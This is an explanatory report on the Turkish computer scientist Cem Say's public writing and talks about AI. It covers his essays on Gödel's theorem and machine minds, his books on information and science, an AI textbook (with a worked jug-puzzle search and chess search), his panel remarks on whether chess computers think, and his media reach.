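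Say and Tanol Türkoğlu spoke at the first session of a conference series on digital culture and AI at Bahçeşehir University, a private university in Istanbul. *Is Artificial Intelligence Our Master or Slave?*, a short notice from Boğaziçi University, gives the date as 27 January but omits the year. The idea of machines as slaves is old. Acar recounts that Aristotle imagined tools that worked by themselves, decided they were impossible, and concluded that slavery was necessary for other people to have leisure.

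In question 44, Say worried about a case that the question in the session's title leaves out. An AI system can be a perfect slave to its owner and, for that reason, help the owner become everybody else's master. It is unknown whether he made this point at Bahçeşehir.

His TEDx talks on AI and robots are easier to check than either of these lectures, because a TEDx recording preserves his argument in his own words. The lecture notices show only that he spoke and on what subject.

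### Gödel's theorem and machine minds

Judging by their titles, three of Say's essays bear on whether a machine could have a mind, though the titles don't show what he concluded. They are "Akla doğru" from 1998 and two essays from 2012. Say lists the one on AI and Gödel's theorem as an eleven-page chapter in a volume about the brain as an information-processing machine.

His 2005 essay explains the theorem itself, by way of a closely related result of Turing's. *proof of godels incompleteness theorem* (2008), a blog post, is a free English translation of it. A program here is a list of commands that a person could carry out with a pencil and some sheets of paper. Some programs halt, and others go on for ever. The proof concerns any formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules, that can make statements about programs, proves only true ones, and allows a mechanical check of every proof.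 The translation muddles two of the sheets, but in a corrected and shortened form its central program, P, works like this:

1. Write the text of commands 2 to 5 on sheet A. (Command 1 contains that text in quotation marks.)
2. Write the whole of P on sheet B, by putting together command 1, with the text from sheet A in its quotation marks, and then the text from sheet A again.
3. Add the words "never halts" after it.
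4. Write the next possible sequence of characters on sheet K, beginning with the shortest.
5. If sheet K contains a proof of the sentence on sheet B, halt. Otherwise, return to command 4.

The first two commands make P copy itself, which prompts the essay's joke that programs can breed as well as living things. After the third, sheet B contains the sentence "P never halts". P then searches every possible text for a proof of that sentence.

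Suppose P halts. It halts only if it finds a proof that it never halts. But the system proves only true statements, so P never halts, a contradiction. P therefore runs for ever. So "P never halts" is true, but the system cannot prove it, because P's search would eventually have found any such proof.

The essay ends without discussing minds. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas had extended the argument to them in 1961. Suppose a machine is equal to the human mind. Its proofs form a system of this kind, so there is a true sentence that it cannot prove, yet a person who follows the argument can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can be equal to a mind. *Will AI Succeed?*, which defends the view that AI can succeed, discusses Lucas's argument alongside Turing's in considering whether a computer could do everything that human mathematicians do.

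Lucas's critics point out that the person knows the sentence is true only by assuming that the system makes no mistakes. A sufficiently strong system can follow the same reasoning and prove that, if it is consistent, P never halts, but it cannot prove its own consistency. To outdo the machine, a person would have to know that it is consistent, and nobody could easily check that for a machine as complicated as a human mind. People also contradict themselves, so the theorem may not apply to them in the way Lucas's argument requires.

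Turing had anticipated the objection in 1950. He accepted that any given machine will fail on some questions, but noted that people often give wrong answers too. Beating one machine on a question it can't answer doesn't mean beating all machines, since another machine might answer that question correctly.

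## Books, television and newspaper columns since 2020

In May 2020, Say published his second popular book, *Yeni Dünya, Yeni Ağ* ("New World, New Web"). His first was a history of thinking machines, while this one is about information, with AI as only one of its topics. *New World, New Net*, the announcement of the book by his department at Boğaziçi University, also mentions physics, biology, economics, cryptography, medicine and philosophy.

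The book has two heroes, Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. Shannon, an American mathematician, showed in 1948 how to measure information. In his system, a message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, the name of the winner of a race between eight equally good runners carries three, and news of a one-in-a-thousand event carries about ten. Because the measure depends only on how unexpected the message is, a string of random letters can contain more information than a sensible sentence of the same length.

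Researchers use the same measure to train and test language programs. Lewis and colleagues reported their bargaining programs' perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average number of bits per word. The imitation program's perplexity of 5.47 corresponds to about 2.45 bits. A large language model learns mostly by lowering this number on a huge collection of text.

### People, states and computers

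According to the announcement, nobody can understand "understanding" without viewing humans as information-processing entities. One chapter moves from atoms to beings with "souls", and then to the soulless beings called states. The book's main addition to Say's account of AI is its description of a person, a state and a computer in the same terms.

If understanding is a kind of information processing, a computer could in principle understand. The American philosopher John Searle rejected that conclusion in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions correctly by following a rule book, and argued that a computer running a program understands no more than this man does. The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the man, the book and his notes together might understand. Shannon's measure of information can't settle the dispute because it doesn't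 depend on what messages mean.

Say also writes about online conflicts between individuals and the "powers that be", and the mathematics involved. A common kind of encryption relies on a number made by multiplying two large primes. Anyone who has the number can encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes, and the known methods for finding them take ordinary computers impractically long. Peter Shor, an American mathematician, proved in 1994 that a large quantum computer could find them quickly. Encryption gives people only partial protection against the oppression Say warned of in question 44 of his first book. A government that can't read two people's messages may still see that they write to each other every night, and it needs little more than that to profile them.

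The book also covers AI in medicine, cancer as a "coding error" in the programs running in human cells, and the hope of living for ever by downloading minds to computers. The announcement calls this last idea a dream, and it is a distant one. Researchers did not publish a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain until 2024, and that brain has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Even a perfect copy might not make anyone immortal, since the original person could survive the scan and would still die.

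Say ends with an argument for optimism. Three years earlier, Boğaziçi University had put a "nightmare" of unemployment in the headline of its interview with him and his colleagues. The optimistic ending doesn't show that he had stopped worrying about work, because the announcement doesn't lay out his argument, and someone can expect AI to destroy many jobs and still think that people will be better off in the long run.

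He said he would have reached his goal if the book made more people love science as he does. He also called science "the truest guide", a phrase of Atatürk's, and used it as the title of his next book, *En Hakiki Mürşit*. That book presents science as a way of thinking and as the invention that led humanity out of the dark ages, and it covers AI as one field among many. According to Boğaziçi University's notice *Cem Say's popular science book published* (2022), it also contains cautionary tales about anti-science beliefs and attacks on academic autonomy. In January 2021 President Erdoğan had appointed a rector from outside Boğaziçi, Say's own university, and staff and students protested for months. The notice is dated 10 April 2022, but Say lists the book under 2021, so the university probably posted the notice late.

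### A textbook for high-school readers

*Yapay Zekâya Giriş* ("Introduction to Artificial Intelligence", 2023) is a more practical book. Say wrote it with Sedat Yalçın and Bahadır Yıldız, who teach at Hisar Schools, a private school in Istanbul. Boğaziçi University says it is for anyone interested in AI who has a high-school education. The book defines AI, gives examples of its use and relates its concepts to the human mind. It then teaches the mathematical and biological ideas behind state-space search, machine learning and evolutionary programming, for students to apply to tasks such as data science and language processing.

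Evolutionary programming takes its method from biology. To make a school timetable, for example, a program could start with a hundred random timetables and count the clashes in each. It would throw away the worst, make slightly altered copies of the best, and repeat, so nobody would have to specify how to remove a particular clash.

State-space search is older and more orderly. A state is a complete description of a situation, and a move changes one state into another. The program takes a starting state, the permitted moves and a goal, and looks for a sequence of moves that leads to the goal.

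The following puzzle is not from the book. You have a tap and two unmarked jugs, one holding 3 litres and the other 5, and you need exactly 4 litres. You may fill a jug, empty it, or pour from one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. Each state is a pair, with the small jug first, so (3,2) means 3 litres in the small jug and 2 in the large one.

A breadth-first search tries every state it can reach in one move, then every state it can reach in two, and so on, skipping any it has already reached.

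| Moves made | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) |
| 1 | (3,0), (0,5) |
| 2 | (3,5), (0,3), (3,2) |
| 3 | (3,3), (0,2) |
| 4 | (1,5), (2,0) |
| 5 | (1,0), (2,5) |
| 6 | (0,1), (3,4) |

The state (3,4) has 4 litres in the large jug, so the search stops. If the program has recorded where each state came from, it can trace the solution backwards. In forward order, the steps are to fill the large jug, pour from it into the small one, empty the small one, pour the remaining 2 litres into it, fill the large jug again, and top up the small one. No shorter solution exists, because the program had already checked every state within five moves of the start.

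The puzzle is easy for a computer because moves from the start can reach only 16 states. Other problems, such as chess, grow much faster. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means considering about 35¹⁰ sequences, or nearly three million billion.

Such a book is particularly useful to Turkish readers because many of the country's best-known computing departments, including Say's own, teach in English. Say also writes on his home page that he is proud of his part in editing and publishing Atatürk's *Geometri*. Atatürk wrote that short schoolbook in the 1930s to give pupils Turkish words for shapes and angles to replace the Ottoman ones.

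### Does a chess computer think?

Say used chess to discuss machine thought at an online panel on AI and art. Üsküdar University's *‘Artificial Intelligence and Art’ Event Held* does not give the day of the event, but the university created the page on 15 December 2020, so the panel took place by then, probably shortly before. The February 2026 date on the page is its latest update.

Say described an algorithm for choosing a move that he teaches "children", probably meaning his students, at the start of an AI course. The computer works out where each possible move would lead after a chain of ten moves, which may take it ten seconds. Say argued that it would not be wrong to say the computer is "thinking" during that time, because it is doing exactly what people call thinking when a person does it.

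The jug method alone isn't enough for chess, because an opponent chooses every second move. The standard solution is to assume the opponent will choose well. Suppose move A leads to a position worth +9 or −5 to the computer, depending on the reply, while move B leads to +1 or +2. The opponent would answer A with the reply worth −5, so the computer plays B. If it examines B first, it can drop A as soon as it finds the −5, without looking at the other reply. Programs skip huge numbers of move sequences this way.

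Say is right that a chess computer thinks about its moves, if "thinking about a move" means working out its consequences in order to choose. A critic could object that a strong player considers only a few moves, mostly ones that experience suggests, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. But people use many verbs without caring about the method. They say that aeroplanes fly, for example, although aeroplanes don't flap their wings.

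The argument doesn't show that the computer experiences anything while it calculates, and Say didn't claim that it does. It also doesn't automatically apply to large language models, which became widely known two years later. A chess program compares possible futures by a procedure that its programmers wrote and can inspect. Researchers have to study a language model to find out whether it does anything similar when it answers a question.

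Refik Anadol, an artist on the panel who makes large digital installations, spoke of feeling that a machine might be a friend. Bager Akbay, another artist on the panel, called AI a tool and said that a person working with one, which he called a cyborg, was still far superior to AI alone. His example was chess, but by 2020 the best programs already played so well that a human partner could add little. Akbay also said that no boss would leave a company to AI and go on holiday. In 2017 Say had worried about jobs, but his reported remarks at the panel are only about chess.

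### Television and the weekly column

In September 2022 Say discussed AI on *Teke Tek Bilim*, a science programme on the news channel Habertürk. The journalist Fatih Altaylı hosted, and the other guests were Yuret and Şeyda Ertekin of Middle East Technical University in Ankara, according to Yuret's blog post *Teke Tek Bilim Programı* (2022). Yuret posted a link to the recording on 20 September but didn't summarise the conversation, so his post doesn't show what Say argued. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten weeks later, so even the recording could show only what Say thought before most of his audience had used a large language model.

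His column in *Oksijen* is a better source for his later views. A weekly column produces about fifty pieces a year, more than all the essays for general readers that he lists from the previous three decades. He also writes for *Herkese Bilim Teknoloji* and posts about science and politics on X. This report does not draw on his columns, articles or interviews from 2023 to 2026, so it leaves open what he thought in those years about large language models, jobs, education, machine consciousness, existential risk and regulation, and whether he has changed his mind since 2017. The textbook doesn't answer these questions, because someone can teach how a program searches or learns without taking a position on whether governments should regulate it.

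### Readers and viewers

Say has reached audiences through national television, a weekly newspaper and four books, but it is hard to tell how large those audiences are. Boğaziçi University's notices do not include printing or sales figures for any of the books. The notices are also publicity from his employer at the time, so their praise for his simple and enjoyable language is not independent.

Independent signs of interest are few and mainly concern his first book, *50 Soruda Yapay Zekâ*. A Turkish AI website's alphabetical list of about a hundred books on AI includes it but none of his later books. In her 2023 review, Şen recommended the first book to students of the history of science and technology and wished she could translate it into English.

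The textbook is the work most likely to have reached schools. Pupils at Hisar have probably used it, since two of its authors teach there and an educational foundation's imprint published it. But Hisar is only one private school, and Boğaziçi's notice doesn't mention any class that has adopted the book.

Sales and view counts would measure only exposure, since people can buy a book without reading it or watch a programme without following it. Şen's remark that the book broadened her perspective is slightly better evidence of an effect, but it is one enthusiastic reader's judgment of herself. Measuring an effect on understanding would require testing people before and after they read the book and comparing them with similar people who didn't read it. Even if 80% of the textbook's readers could solve the jug puzzle systematically, compared with 20% of other pupils, many of those readers might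 already have been able to solve it if most of them came from a programming club. No test of this kind is known for any of Say's books or broadcasts.
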